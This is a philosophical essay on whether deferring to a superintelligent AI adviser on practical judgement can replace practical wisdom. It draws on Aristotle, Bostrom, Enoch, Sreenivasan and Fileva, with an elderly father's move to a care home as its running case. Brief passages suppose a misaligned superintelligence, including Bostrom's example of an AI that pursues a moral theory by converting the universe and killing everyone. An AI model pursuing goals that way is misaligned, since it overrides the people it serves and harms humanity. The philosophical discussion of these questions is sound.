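# Deferring to superintelligent AI on practical judgement, and whether deference can replace practical wisdom

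## Deference, practical wisdom and superintelligence

Epistemic deference means forming and keeping a belief because another source holds or states it. People defer to doctors, weather forecasters and maps, and few people object. Philosophers disagree about whether deference is also appropriate for practical judgements, which concern what to do in a particular situation, all things considered. The disagreement began as an old question about obeying the wise. Artificial intelligence now raises the question of whether following a machine's advice would be enough if it judged better than any human what people should do, or whether they would still need wisdom of their own.

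A widower of 86 who lives alone has fallen twice since the spring and is in hospital with a broken wrist. He wants to go home. His daughter, who has a job and two teenagers, must decide, as many families must, whether to press him to move into a care home. His mind is sound, so the final decision is his, but he could not manage at home without her help, and her opinion will weigh heavily.

About 410,000 older people lived in care or nursing homes in the UK in 2019, according to Robinson and Fisher (2023) in *Experiences of moving an older parent into a care home*. They interviewed 13 people who had actively helped move a parent, and who remembered a stressful negotiation among several parties and feelings of grief, guilt and relief. The move usually follows a crisis. In an earlier sample of 306 nursing-home residents that they cite, 78% had moved in after a hospital stay. Stevenson, Burton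 and colleagues (2025), in *One Chance to Get it Right*, studied six moves from Scottish hospitals to care homes, talking to the patients, their relatives and the staff. Relatives often dwelt on the worst case, a fall followed by hours on the floor. No single fact settles a case like that of one 94-year-old patient, who disliked the idea of a care home but accepted it because his family worried and because it was probably the only way to stay out of hospital.

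Suppose now that the daughter can consult an AI adviser that judges such matters better than any human being. She could ask it for facts, such as how likely a man in her father's condition is to fall again within a year. She could ask for the reasons for and against the move, and which of them matter more in his case. Or she could ask for a verdict and be told "He should move", without any reasons. With only the facts, she would still have to do most of the deliberating, but with the verdict she would not have to do any, unless she chose to work through the question again herself.

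### What counts as deferring

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference by what sustains a belief as well as what first produced it. The adviser might recommend the move and point out that the father has stopped using the stairs, eats one meal a day and rings his daughter at night because he is frightened. She knew each of these things but had never put them together. Now she sees for herself that the independent life she wanted to protect has already gone. The advice prompted her belief, but her own grasp of the reasons sustains it, so on Howell's definition she has not deferred. She would have deferred if she had skipped the explanation and believed the verdict because it came from the adviser.

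The definition gives a rough test: the daughter has deferred if she would drop her belief should the adviser reverse its verdict without giving reasons. If she had seen the reasons for the original verdict, the reversal would give her cause to re-examine them, given how good the adviser is, but she would still have those reasons to assess.

She can ask for reasons and still be deferring. She might accept on trust that her father's fear matters more than his attachment to the house, and repeat this to her brother without being able to say why it does. She would then be deferring about the reason. Howell allows that people can learn why something is right in this way, much as children learn from their elders. The source also doesn't have to be another person. Someone with amnesia who finds out what she used to believe, and takes up the belief again for that reason, defers to her former self.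 When the source is an AI, its "belief" can simply mean the answer it gives, so the definition does not depend on machines having minds.

Howell also distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action. Unsure of his own taste in clothes, he might always wear the shirt his wife recommends without believing that it looks best. Similarly, the daughter could press her father to move into a home because the adviser's record is better than hers, yet be unable to believe that he belongs there. Her father would get the same care whether or not she believed it. Accurate advice does most of its good through what people do with it, so if something is lost when the daughter also adopts the adviser's belief, the loss is more likely to be in her than in her father's treatment. Howell finds it plausible that deferring in action is harmless with shirts but not with morals. Epistemic deference in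 the strict sense concerns belief, but belief and action are hard to separate with practical advice, since the daughter asked in order to act.

### Facts, weighing and values

Whether the father should move is partly a moral question, and the daughter can defer on different parts of it. Deferring on the facts behind the question is what Howell calls empirical moral deference. For example, the adviser forecasts that her father would very probably fall again at home with nobody there, and she concludes from this that it would be wrong to send him home. Howell sees little wrong with this kind of deference, and compares it to rejecting meat on the word of someone who knows the science of animal suffering. His one reservation is that it might be irresponsible to take even the facts on another's word when the moral stakes are terribly high.

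In derivative moral deference, the daughter keeps her own values but relies on the adviser to apply them. She believes that she ought to respect her father's wishes, keep him safe and make time for her children, but she cannot tell which should give way. She asks the adviser what follows from these commitments and believes the answer. In Howell's own case, a believer asks a priest whether to lie to his parents about how well they brought him up, when honesty conflicts with honouring them. The priest works out the answer from the believer's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed an AI for a similar role, which would be disinterested and consistent but would take the user's own principles into account. They argue that it would enhance people's moral autonomy, which is easier to accept if the user can follow its reasoning. Howell finds derivative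 deference more troubling the less the person deferring knows about where the verdict comes from. The daughter might know that the adviser is using her values but not which ones, or she might not know that the values are hers at all.

In foundational moral deference, the daughter adopts the adviser's values themselves. She has always assumed that a parent's safety comes first. The adviser tells her that a competent adult's choice of where to live deserves respect even when it seriously endangers him. She accepts this principle on the adviser's authority, although it doesn't follow from anything she believed before.

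Howell says that the cases seem increasingly problematic in this order. This reports his impression and is not yet an argument, but the cases do differ. When the daughter trusts only a forecast, the values and the weighing are both hers. When she hands over the weighing, she can still in principle recognise that the result follows from what she cares about, or object that it does not. When she takes over a new value, she has no earlier commitment to check it against. Her father will notice the difference if he asks why he has to go, or why she has changed her mind. He can argue with "You would fall" as an answer. "It came out that way when everything was weighed" is a poor answer, and "I have learned that this matters more" is hardly an answer at all if she cannot say why it matters.

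In practice, the parts of a judgement overlap. Even a seemingly factual question, such as how well residents do in a particular home, depends on whether doing well means fewer falls or more contentment. The verdict "He should move" might rest on a forecast, on the daughter's own priorities, or on a principle that she would reject if she saw it written down. If she asks only for the verdict, she cannot tell which kind of deference this is.

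### Practical wisdom

If the daughter did the work herself and did it well, she would be exercising practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, Aristotle's name for the settled ability to deliberate well about how to live and act. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BCE, he attributes it to people who deliberate well about what makes for a good life in general, not just health or strength.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from technical skill. Making something aims at a product beyond the activity, as building aims at a house, whereas acting well is its own end. He also says that deliberate error counts less against a person's skill than unwitting error does, but more against their practical wisdom. A physiotherapist who deliberately demonstrates a bad way to lift a patient still knows how to lift, but a daughter who knowingly wrongs her father shows that she lacks practical wisdom.

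Practical wisdom also differs from theoretical knowledge. Aristotle's examples are Thales and Anaxagoras, early Greek philosophers who knew difficult and remarkable things but not what was to their own advantage. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars, which comes from experience, so he thinks the young can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows that chicken is healthy. Similarly, a textbook on frailty in old age gives the daughter general knowledge, but she also needs to know that her father hates eating with strangers and says he is fine when he isn't.

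Philosophers today accept the core of this account but disagree about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports Jason Swartwood's view that practical wisdom is the intellectual virtue behind reliably good decisions about how to live, all things considered. Stephen Grimm holds that a wise person must know what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. Swartwood models wisdom on the expert decision-making of people such as firefighters, so he treats it as closer to a skill than Aristotle did. The difficulty for skill models is that people expect the wise to advise others and to deliberate about ends, and a skilled person may be unable to do either.

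Some philosophers hold that wisdom consists in understanding, not just knowledge, partly because they think that someone whose knowledge of how to live came only from testimony would not be wise. If they are right, a daughter who follows a flawless adviser all her life does not become wise by doing so. But she might reasonably ask why she needs to be wise when she can get a better judgement than her own whenever she wants one.

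### The perfect adviser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such an intellect could work out the father's options, and where each would lead, better than any relative, doctor or priest. But Bostrom does not assume that it would care about the father. Cognitive power could serve goals that have nothing to do with human good, so the debate about deference has to assume a perfect adviser, meaning a superintelligence that is also reliable, honest and aligned with human values.

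Calling one judge better than another also assumes that judgements can be right or wrong. Howell assumes, for the sake of argument, that moral judgements can be true and objective and that some people know many moral truths. A reader who doesn't accept objective moral truths can still make sense of an adviser like Giubilini and Savulescu's, which could be right or wrong about what a user's own values imply.

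One Aristotelian worry is that people who hand over their practical judgements to machines that judge well will lose the ability to make them, and with it part of what makes a human life go well. Critics reply that people should simply follow a better judge, because bad judgement hurts people, such as a father who breaks his hip, and the practice it gives the judge is no comfort to them. The two sides disagree about whether deference leaves out anything that matters once the verdicts are right, and whether that thing is worth the harm that worse judgement causes.

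Others have taken positions similar to the critic's. Bostrom proposed deferring to a superintelligence whenever feasible. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes beyond taking advice and argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs "once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested". The priorities of these AIs would sometimes change in response to moral argument, so people who relied on them could end up living by new values as well as new verdicts.

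Philosophers assume a perfect adviser in order to isolate the objection to deference itself. If the daughter's adviser were biased, or paid by a care-home company, she would have obvious grounds for caution about that adviser, which better engineering or better law might remove. If something still seems to be missing when the adviser is perfect, the fault must lie in deferring. Howell reasons this way when he says that a shortage of identifiable moral experts is only a contingent feature of the world, and that simply deferring to a source known to be reliable would still seem less than ideal. This method is limited because the daughter in the story knows that her adviser is perfect, and no real user starts with that knowledge.

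No existing system is a perfect adviser. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) observes that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts, but warns that blind deference could leave people over-reliant on systems with biases or hidden errors. Deference makes hidden errors harder to catch, because a user who has deferred no longer examines the reasons that might expose them.

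## Aristotle's question: why not obey the wise as a patient obeys a doctor?

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, after explaining what practical wisdom is, Aristotle asks what use it is and raises a case for deferring to other people. People who want to be healthy follow a doctor's instructions instead of learning medicine. If some people already have practical wisdom, it seems the rest could likewise obey them without acquiring it themselves.

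Aristotle's puzzle is whether practical wisdom, which concerns what is just, noble and good, is of any use. Good people do such things anyway because of their character, so knowing about them seems to add nothing, just as knowing medicine makes healthy people no healthier. Perhaps the purpose of practical wisdom is to help people become good, but those who are already good don't need that help, and everyone else could get it by obeying someone wise. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a commentary published in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, treats this as a dilemma that exploits an ambiguity in the word "healthy", which can describe a complexion that expresses health or a diet that produces it. Similarly, practical wisdom could be knowledge of how good people typically act, which is useless without good character, or knowledge of what makes people good, which they can get from an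 adviser, like a prescription.

Critics today make the same objection with a superintelligence in place of the wise person. Aristotle makes the same simplification as philosophers who imagine a perfect adviser, since he doesn't reply that wise people are rare or make mistakes. But his patients want health for themselves, and his obedient people want to become good, whereas in the daughter's case her father has the most to gain or lose. Aristotle's replies mostly concern what the obedient person lacks, so they could all be correct without showing that the father would be worse off.

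In W. D. Ross's translation, people without practical wisdom can instead "obey others who have it". The Greek verb, *peithesthai*, can also mean to be persuaded. The puzzle is about deference only if people obey without understanding the reasons. The comparison with medicine suggests that they do, because patients can take a drug without knowing how it works.

### Judging well as part of living well

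Aristotle first replies that practical wisdom would be worth choosing even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of one part of the soul. He adds that wisdom does produce happiness, but as health produces health, not as medicine does. Medical knowledge is separate from the health it restores, so the patient benefits equally whoever has the knowledge. But if judging well is itself part of living well, nobody can do it for someone else, just as a physiotherapist can tell the father which exercises will strengthen his wrist but cannot do them for him.

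Both replies assume that using reason well is part of a good human life. Aristotle defends this assumption in Book I with what philosophers call the function argument:

1. There is a highest good, which people want only for its own sake. They call it happiness, or living well.
2. When something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. A good lyre-player, for example, plays the lyre well.
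3. Human beings have a function, as carpenters, tanners, eyes and hands do.
4. This function must be peculiar to human beings. It cannot be growth, which plants share, or perception, which animals share.
5. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason.
6. Performing a function well means performing it with the virtue, or excellence, that belongs to it.
7. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

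Critics have questioned each of the first four premises. Desire may be empty and vain, as Aristotle thinks it would be without a highest good, or people's aims may end in several different things. The premise that human beings have a function is also doubtful. The eye serves the body and the carpenter serves people who need houses, but it is not obvious what a human being as such is for. Even if people had a function, performing it might not be good for them, just as cutting well makes a knife a good one without benefiting the knife. The early utilitarians identified happiness with pleasure and the absence of pain, and on their view a daughter who defers and worries less may be happier for it.

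Aristotle requires the human function to be peculiar to human beings, which causes a further difficulty once machines can reason. If sharing an activity with animals disqualifies it as the human function, sharing it with a perfect adviser should too. A defender could reply that Aristotle is comparing only living species, or that the function need only be characteristic of human life. But perception is also characteristic of human life, so the second reply gives up the test that ruled perception out.

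The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* reports a common complaint that the argument is too general. It might show that living well consists in exercising some skills, but not that justice, courage and temperance are among them. One possible defence is that Book I gives only an outline, which Aristotle fills in later. The argument leaves a similar gap about deference, because reason has uses other than deciding where a father should live. If the daughter left such decisions to the adviser and spent the time on mathematics, she would still be using her reason, perhaps very well. Aristotle ranks contemplation above practical virtue, and says that a life of practical virtue is happy only "in a secondary degree". He adds that the contemplative person lives among other people and so chooses to act virtuously, but this does not imply that such a person must make every decision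 unaided.

People can reject the idea of a human function and still value judging for themselves, apart from the results. If they are right to value it, a life of complete deference lacks something even when the adviser is perfect. The daughter may still be right to defer about her father. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thinks happiness also depends on goods such as friends and wealth, and that the death of good friends or children can endanger it. If she insists on using her own judgement and gets it wrong, her father's health may suffer, and the function argument gives her no way to weigh that harm against what she would lose by deferring.

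Aristotle divides the part of the soul that has reason into an element that thinks and an element that obeys, as one obeys a father. On one reading of this division, the deferring daughter does quite well, because her desires and actions would obey excellent reasoning. But Aristotle is describing two elements of one person, whose desires follow her own reason, whereas the daughter's would follow the adviser's. The element of her that thinks would have little to do beyond choosing whom to consult.

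### Doing just acts and being just

Practical wisdom still does not seem to make anyone more able to act well. Aristotle answers that people can do just acts without being just. Some do what the law commands, and everything a good person should, but do it unwillingly, in ignorance or for an ulterior reason. To be good, they must do these acts by choice and for the sake of the acts themselves.

In Book II, Aristotle had already discussed acting on someone else's suggestion. Anyone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at another person's suggestion, but a grammarian produces it from his own knowledge of grammar. He sets a higher standard for virtue than for skill. A well-made product is good however its maker came to make it, but to act justly, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

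A daughter who defers may partly meet this standard. If she has cared for her father for years and consults the adviser because she wants to do right by him, her motive is good and her character is firm. But she chooses the move only because she believes it is right, without knowing what makes it right. Aristotle says that someone who reaches the right act through a false premise has not deliberated well. Her premise, that the adviser recommends the move, is true, but like a false premise it doesn't state what makes the move right. Yet Aristotle also says in Book II that, compared with choice and character, knowledge matters little or not at all for possessing the virtues, so it is unclear how much a well-meaning person loses by lacking it.

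Anyone who replies this way concedes a lot, because people who obey for the wrong reasons still do what they should. If a daughter defers to a perfect adviser about her father's care, he gets the right care, though he may also want her to understand why she is asking him to leave his house. The distinction between doing just acts and being just gives her a reason to want more than the adviser's verdict, but no reason to reject it.

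In the next chapter, Aristotle ties good character more closely to practical wisdom. Children and animals can be brave or mild by nature, but natural virtue without reason does harm, just as a strong body without sight stumbles badly. To be virtuous in the strict sense, a person must have the right rule within her as well as act in accordance with it. This answer to the puzzle rests on the claim that a person has practical wisdom if and only if she has virtue of character, and *Reason in Action in Aristotle* reports that scholars agree on this claim. If acting well requires virtue, and virtue requires practical wisdom, then nobody can act well in the full sense without practical wisdom.

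The comparison with blindness is less persuasive when the adviser is perfect, because a strong man who cannot see need not stumble if he has a reliable guide. He still lacks sight, and the daughter would still lack virtue in the strict sense, but that follows from Aristotle's definition. The definition gives no reason to think strict virtue matters when a guide is always available.

### Goals, means and cleverness

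Aristotle also says that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes the things that lead to it right. On the traditional reading, the daughter's good character makes her want what is best for her father, and she uses practical wisdom to work out how to achieve it. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* objects that this would be a poor answer to the puzzle, because if practical wisdom only finds means, she can ask someone else for them, as the puzzle proposed.

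The commentary argues instead that practical wisdom has a second task, which is to carry out the decision in a way that expresses the person's own knowledge of what is fine. The daughter may be told that her father should move and still not know how to raise the subject, when to stop talking, or what to do if he goes quiet. She has to adjust to him as they talk, which is easier if she understands why he should move. An adviser that gave only a verdict would leave all of this to her, but a perfect adviser could speak into her ear throughout the conversation. Every sentence she said might then be the right one, and she would only be reciting it. Her father might mind a great deal if he found out, though a perfect adviser would presumably foresee this and tell her to talk to him without its help.

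Finding the means to a goal requires what Aristotle calls cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. He praises cleverness when the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. A clever bad man can calculate correctly and get himself a great evil. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true grasp of what is best. Nobody can have that grasp, or be practically wise, without being good, because wickedness makes people wrong about where their practical reasoning should start.

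By this standard, a superintelligence indifferent to human good would be very clever but not wise. Assuming a perfect adviser rules out this case, but it does not make the user good. Suppose the daughter's real aim is to stop the telephone ringing at night. An adviser that only worked out what followed from her priorities could find her an effective way to get her father into a care home, and he would suffer because she deferred to it.

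A perfect adviser would object to her goal, and she would then have to accept a better one on its authority. Aristotle gives a reason to doubt that she would. He says that people who live by passion do not listen to arguments against what they want, or do not understand them if they do listen. The people who most need to defer on values may therefore be the least willing to do it. This seriously limits deference in practice, but it doesn't show that a good person would be wrong to obey a perfect adviser.

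### Taking advice as second best

Aristotle does not look down on people who take advice. In Book I he quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the person who knows everything himself first and the person who listens second: "Good, he that hearkens when men counsel right". Hesiod calls only the person who neither knows nor listens useless. Aristotle quotes these lines while explaining who can profit from lectures on ethics. People with a good upbringing already accept that certain acts are right, so they do not need the reasons at the start.

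People also begin to acquire virtue by following others. Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building, and children do such acts largely because their elders tell them to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thinks that childhood habits produce a low-grade form of virtue. As people think more for themselves, they form a larger picture of human life and deliberate better. A child who defers is therefore on the way to practical wisdom, but an adult who never stops deferring may not be. The modern argument that machines deprive people of practice in judging builds on this worry.

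Yet Aristotle expects most adults to go on obeying. In Book X he says that laws must cover the whole of life, because most people respond to necessity and punishment more than to argument. He describes law as a rule that comes from a sort of practical wisdom, and observes that people hate a man who opposes their impulses, even rightly, but don't find the law burdensome when it does the same. In Book VI he also tells readers to attend to the unproved opinions of experienced, older and practically wise people no less than to demonstrations, because experience has given such people an eye for what is right. The daughter could take this as a reason to give great weight to a good adviser's verdict, even without an explanation. But attending to an opinion is different from obeying it, and Aristotle has a separate name, "understanding", for the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about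 practical matters.

The authorities Aristotle had in mind could not tell people what to do in every case. Laws are general, and Aristotle notes that rest and fasting are good for fever as a rule but perhaps not for a particular patient. A father's guidance fits his own children better, but he cannot follow them through every decision of their adult lives. Aristotle says that particular cases fall under no fixed rules, so people must consider for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. Anyone who obeyed the wise would therefore still have had to deliberate often. With a perfect adviser always at hand, Hesiod's good listener would never have to deliberate, so he could get almost everything right while remaining second best, all his life, to the person who works things out for himself.

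## Bostrom's proposal to defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible

Aristotle's good listener relied on laws and elders that could not guide every decision. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed deferring to a superintelligence, which would not have that limit. He was asking what goal its designers should give it, supposing they could give it any goal. If the machine became powerful enough to shape the whole future, a mistake in the goal could be permanent.

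### Leaving the choice of values to the AI

Bostrom doubts that designers could choose well by relying on their own moral views. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Past societies accepted practices that now seem appalling, such as burning cats for entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris. People today very likely make grave moral mistakes too, and designers who wrote their convictions into a superintelligence would lock those mistakes in. Even designers who found the right theory could get the details wrong. If they knew that only pleasure has value, they would still have to decide how to weigh its intensity against its duration, and whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one.

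Bostrom's solution is indirect normativity. The designers describe abstractly what the right values must be like, and the AI works out which values fit the description. His main example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI would try to do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these idealised wishes broadly agree and it could predict them fairly confidently.

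Designers could instead tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it find out what that is. Bostrom warns that this might be disastrous for human beings. If the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might turn the accessible universe into machinery for producing pleasure, and everyone would die. Even if that were the right act, he says he would be inclined to keep one galaxy for people. He could therefore believe a superintelligence about what morality requires and still not want it done.

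### The argument and its hedges

Behind indirect normativity is a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls the principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligence's beliefs are "(probably, on most topics) more likely than ours to be true", so people should defer to its opinion "whenever feasible". He gives one premise and a conclusion. To reach a verdict about the widower of 86 and the care home, the argument needs some further steps:

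1. Probably, on most topics, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true.
2. Whether the father should move is one of those topics.
3. When people know that another source's belief is more likely than their own to be true, they should adopt it.
4. The daughter can find out what the superintelligence believes about the move.
5. She should therefore adopt its belief.

Bostrom says "probably" because he is making a forecast about a machine that nobody has built. A superintelligence by definition reasons better than people, but it can still reach false beliefs from bad assumptions. He lists the AI's initial assumptions about the world among the things designers would have to choose.

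Bostrom's phrase "on most topics" allows for exceptions, which he does not list. The daughter may have information that the machine lacks, such as what her father said last night, but she can provide it. A question with no true answer would be a more serious exception, because no amount of intelligence would help. Someone could accept Bostrom's principle and still deny that it applies to practical questions.

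"Whenever feasible" covers the obvious obstacles to deferring, such as having no time to ask. A less obvious obstacle is that the premise concerns what the superintelligence believes, but the daughter has only what it tells her. The two match only if the superintelligence is honest, as the perfect adviser is assumed to be.

Bostrom does not state the step from "more likely to be true" to "we should adopt it". The step seems harmless for factual questions, such as how often men of 86 fall. But Bostrom recognises that people may care about more than accuracy in practical questions. He says that they might resent a superintelligence, even a benevolent one, that managed every detail of their lives. They might prefer to run their own lives and sometimes make mistakes, with the superintelligence as a safety net. In his view, one attraction of coherent extrapolated volition is that the AI would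 step back if people's idealised wishes favoured this. People could then defer to the AI about how much to defer, and still make most of their decisions themselves.

Bostrom's reasons for distrusting human judgement also apply better to choosing a superintelligence's goals than to the daughter's decision about a care home. He says mistakes are especially likely when a decision is unfamiliar, and nobody has ever chosen a superintelligence's goals. Many families have had to decide about a care home, and some can reverse the decision if it goes badly. But the principle can apply even where human judgement is decent, because it only requires the superintelligence's judgement to be better.

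### The risk to other people

The philosopher David Enoch, who wrote *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014), gives a moral reason for following the better judge. The abstract of his draft *Moral Deference* sets out the central argument. Other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Someone who relies on her own judgement when she knows of a more reliable judge takes a greater risk than necessary. Deferring can therefore be admirable, and sometimes morally required.

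*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) reports an example from Enoch in which a member of parliament must vote on a war. She has thought about it carefully and believes that the war is just. But she has misjudged several earlier wars, while a colleague with the same information judged them correctly, and the colleague thinks this one is unjust. If she followed her own judgement, she would expose people she will never meet to a greater risk of being killed without justification. She may value reaching her own conclusion, but they would hardly accept this as a reason for the added risk. Enoch thinks that when the stakes are this high, the reasons to get the answer right can outweigh any reasons not to defer.

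Since the colleague has no extra facts, the member would be deferring to his moral judgement and not just to his information. Howell's reservation about taking another's word when the moral stakes are very high seems to count against this. High stakes are a reason to check an adviser's record, but once the member has checked it and found it better than her own, they are no reason to prefer her own judgement.

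Pessimists about moral deference, who think it defective in a way that other deference is not, can object that other things are never equal, because a person always loses something by deferring. In the war case, however, that loss would fall on the member, while other people would bear the risk of her mistake. Similarly, if the daughter chose badly, her father would be the one to lie on the floor with a broken hip or spend his last years somewhere he hates. Enoch's argument has much less force when a mistake would affect only the person who makes it. If the daughter is choosing between learning Italian and the piano, she wrongs nobody by choosing badly, so she has no duty to anyone else to take the better advice.

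### Sreenivasan's defence

Enoch allows that there is something "fishy" about moral deference and tries to explain it. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, denies that there is anything to excuse, at least in the basic case. He imagines a host whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The host has a baby, a very small apartment and no spare couch. He could let his cousin sleep on the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with a larger place to take him in. Paying would be a strain, and he has no idea whether generosity requires it. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity. She says that he needn't pay and can let his cousin choose between the friend's couch and the floor. He believes her but does not see why she is right.

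Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better if the host understood. But suppose the host has tried to understand and can't. He can believe Gina, guess, or do nothing, and none of these would give him understanding. So in Sreenivasan's view, the value of understanding is no reason against deferring to Gina, rather than a reason that accuracy outweighs.

In a variation on the case, the host could work out the answer himself. Sreenivasan thinks this might be best, depending on how likely the host is to get it right and how much a mistake would matter. He reports that Enoch argues for the stricter view that working it out is never best when deferring is more likely to give the right answer. Sreenivasan says that if the host ought to work it out but defers to Gina instead, the host's mistake is to give up on working it out, and he would make the same mistake by guessing. The objection is therefore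 not specific to deference.

This reply seems too quick. Hardly anyone stops thinking about a moral problem in order to guess, but people may well stop because they can ask someone like Gina. If the host gives up thinking because he has a reliable adviser, the objection to giving up is in practice an objection to how he uses that adviser.

The basic case may also be less common with a perfect adviser. Sreenivasan has to suppose that Gina cannot explain her judgement, or that the host cannot follow the explanation. A perfect adviser would be endlessly patient and good at explaining, so the daughter could usually have both the right verdict and the reasons for it. His argument would help her most in an emergency, or when the reasons were too complicated for any human to follow. A superintelligence could really have reasons that complicated, and the questions they bear on might include some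 of the most important.

Sreenivasan also replies to the objection that there are no moral experts to defer to. Even if every normal adult could in principle work out what morality requires, some would still have learned more than others. Children rightly defer to their parents, and the difference in moral learning doesn't disappear when they grow up. But he thinks it is easier to be reliable about one virtue than about what to do all things considered. Gina may know exactly what generosity requires and still be poor at deciding what to do when generosity conflicts with fairness. Her advice leaves the host to judge whether anything besides generosity matters. The daughter wants to know what to do all things considered, and Sreenivasan thinks very few people can reliably tell her. A superintelligence might therefore have its greatest advantage over human advisers on questions like hers.

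### A presumption against deferring

Fileva gives what is probably the pessimists' best answer. She concedes that cases like Enoch's refute the extreme view that competent adults should never defer on moral questions, but argues that they refute only that view. She holds that moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent", so a person needs a reason for it in each case. People need no such reason to defer on most other things. Someone can let a friend calculate a restaurant tip merely for convenience, but if he lets the friend decide a moral question for him, people expect him at least to have tried to think it through first.

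High stakes can supply the reason, so Fileva can accept Enoch's conclusion about the war. But she does not think that the other person's greater reliability is always enough. Her example is an academic who has agreed to review a manuscript and finds that the second reviewer is better qualified. The second reviewer's verdict is more likely to be right, but it would generally be inappropriate for the academic simply to copy it, since an editor who asks for two reviews presumably wants two judgements.

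The reviewer is a counterexample to Bostrom's unstated step, because a person's role can require her own judgement even when a better one is available. It is less clear that moral questions put everyone in such a role. Fileva thinks they do something similar. She traces the unease about moral deference to people's commitment to "collective moral governance", and so to the believer's role in a moral community. The daughter might feel a little of this unease at a family meeting in the hospital if she, her brother and the doctor had all adopted the same adviser's answer, because they would have only one opinion between them.

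Bostrom and Fileva disagree less in practice than it first seems. Bostrom treats deference as the default, whereas Fileva requires a reason for it. But in Sreenivasan's basic case, the host has already tried and failed to work out the answer, which is the effort Fileva expects of him. She would object to someone who took every moral question straight to the adviser because it was easier.

An optimist could still question how strong the presumption is. Fileva defends it partly because it fits people's intuitions and practices, but these developed when the best available judges were only somewhat wiser than everyone else. People might reasonably change their practices if they had a perfect adviser. The presumption gives the daughter a good reason to think before she asks the adviser, but if she still disagrees with its answer and her father's safety is at stake, it gives her little reason to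 trust her own verdict instead.

### Whether there is an answer to know

So far the argument has assumed that practical questions have right answers. Bostrom's earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) claims only that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than people "in so far as they have correct answers" that reasoning and evidence can reach. Bostrom suggested that people who were unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have evaluated that outcome after thinking for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. That question could have a true answer even if there were no objective moral truths, because it is about the people asking.

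In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argues that unease about moral deference is a problem for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, and some are hard to discover, then some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. In *Moral Testimony* (2016), Fletcher describes a tourist on his way to a boxing match who asks a friend where the stadium is and believes her answer. She then tells him that it is wrong to watch boxing, and he believes that too and goes back to his hotel. Most people find only the second belief odd.

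Anti-realists can easily explain the difference. If moral judgements express feelings, for example, the friend has no independent fact to report about boxing, although she does have one about the stadium. McGrath does not conclude that realism is false. She thinks one reply is more promising than the others, but she mainly wants to show how hard the puzzle is.

If the anti-realists are right, there are no correct basic values for a superintelligence to discover. But the oddness of moral deference is weak evidence for anti-realism. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the unease to deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, the unease should fade when the adviser is known to be better placed. Enoch's explanation is that people expect moral judgements to come with the right emotions, directed at the particular things that make an act right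 or wrong. The tourist, for example, turned back without feeling any distaste for the blows. Fletcher points out that it also seems odd to defer about whether a painting is beautiful or what is good for oneself. People can surely be mistaken about what is good for them, so a question can have an answer even when it seems odd to take that answer from someone else.

Much practical advice would remain useful whichever side is right. Fletcher discusses a case from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which someone wonders whether to lend rent money to a friend addicted to heroin. His mother tells him to wait until the friend gets his life together. Although this sounds like pure moral advice, the son can take it as evidence that the loan would help his friend avoid facing the addiction, because he knows that he and his mother care about roughly the same things. Similarly, if the daughter knows that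 the adviser shares her priorities, she can infer from "He should move" that her father is in more danger at home than she thought.

### Choices settled by commitment

Some personal choices may lack an answer for another reason. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student could go to England to join the Free French, or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre thought no moral doctrine could settle the choice, and told him he was free and had to choose. He also remarked that people who ask for advice have often half decided already, because they pick an adviser knowing roughly what they will be told.

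The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more precise account of such choices. Suppose the daughter could cut her working hours and care for her father at home, or keep her job and pay for carers. Neither seems better. If the two options were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as an extra £200 a year in her salary, would make it better. But she is still torn after the pay rise, so they were not equal. Chang calls options like these "on a par". She holds that people can commit themselves to one of them, and that doing so creates a new reason for it.

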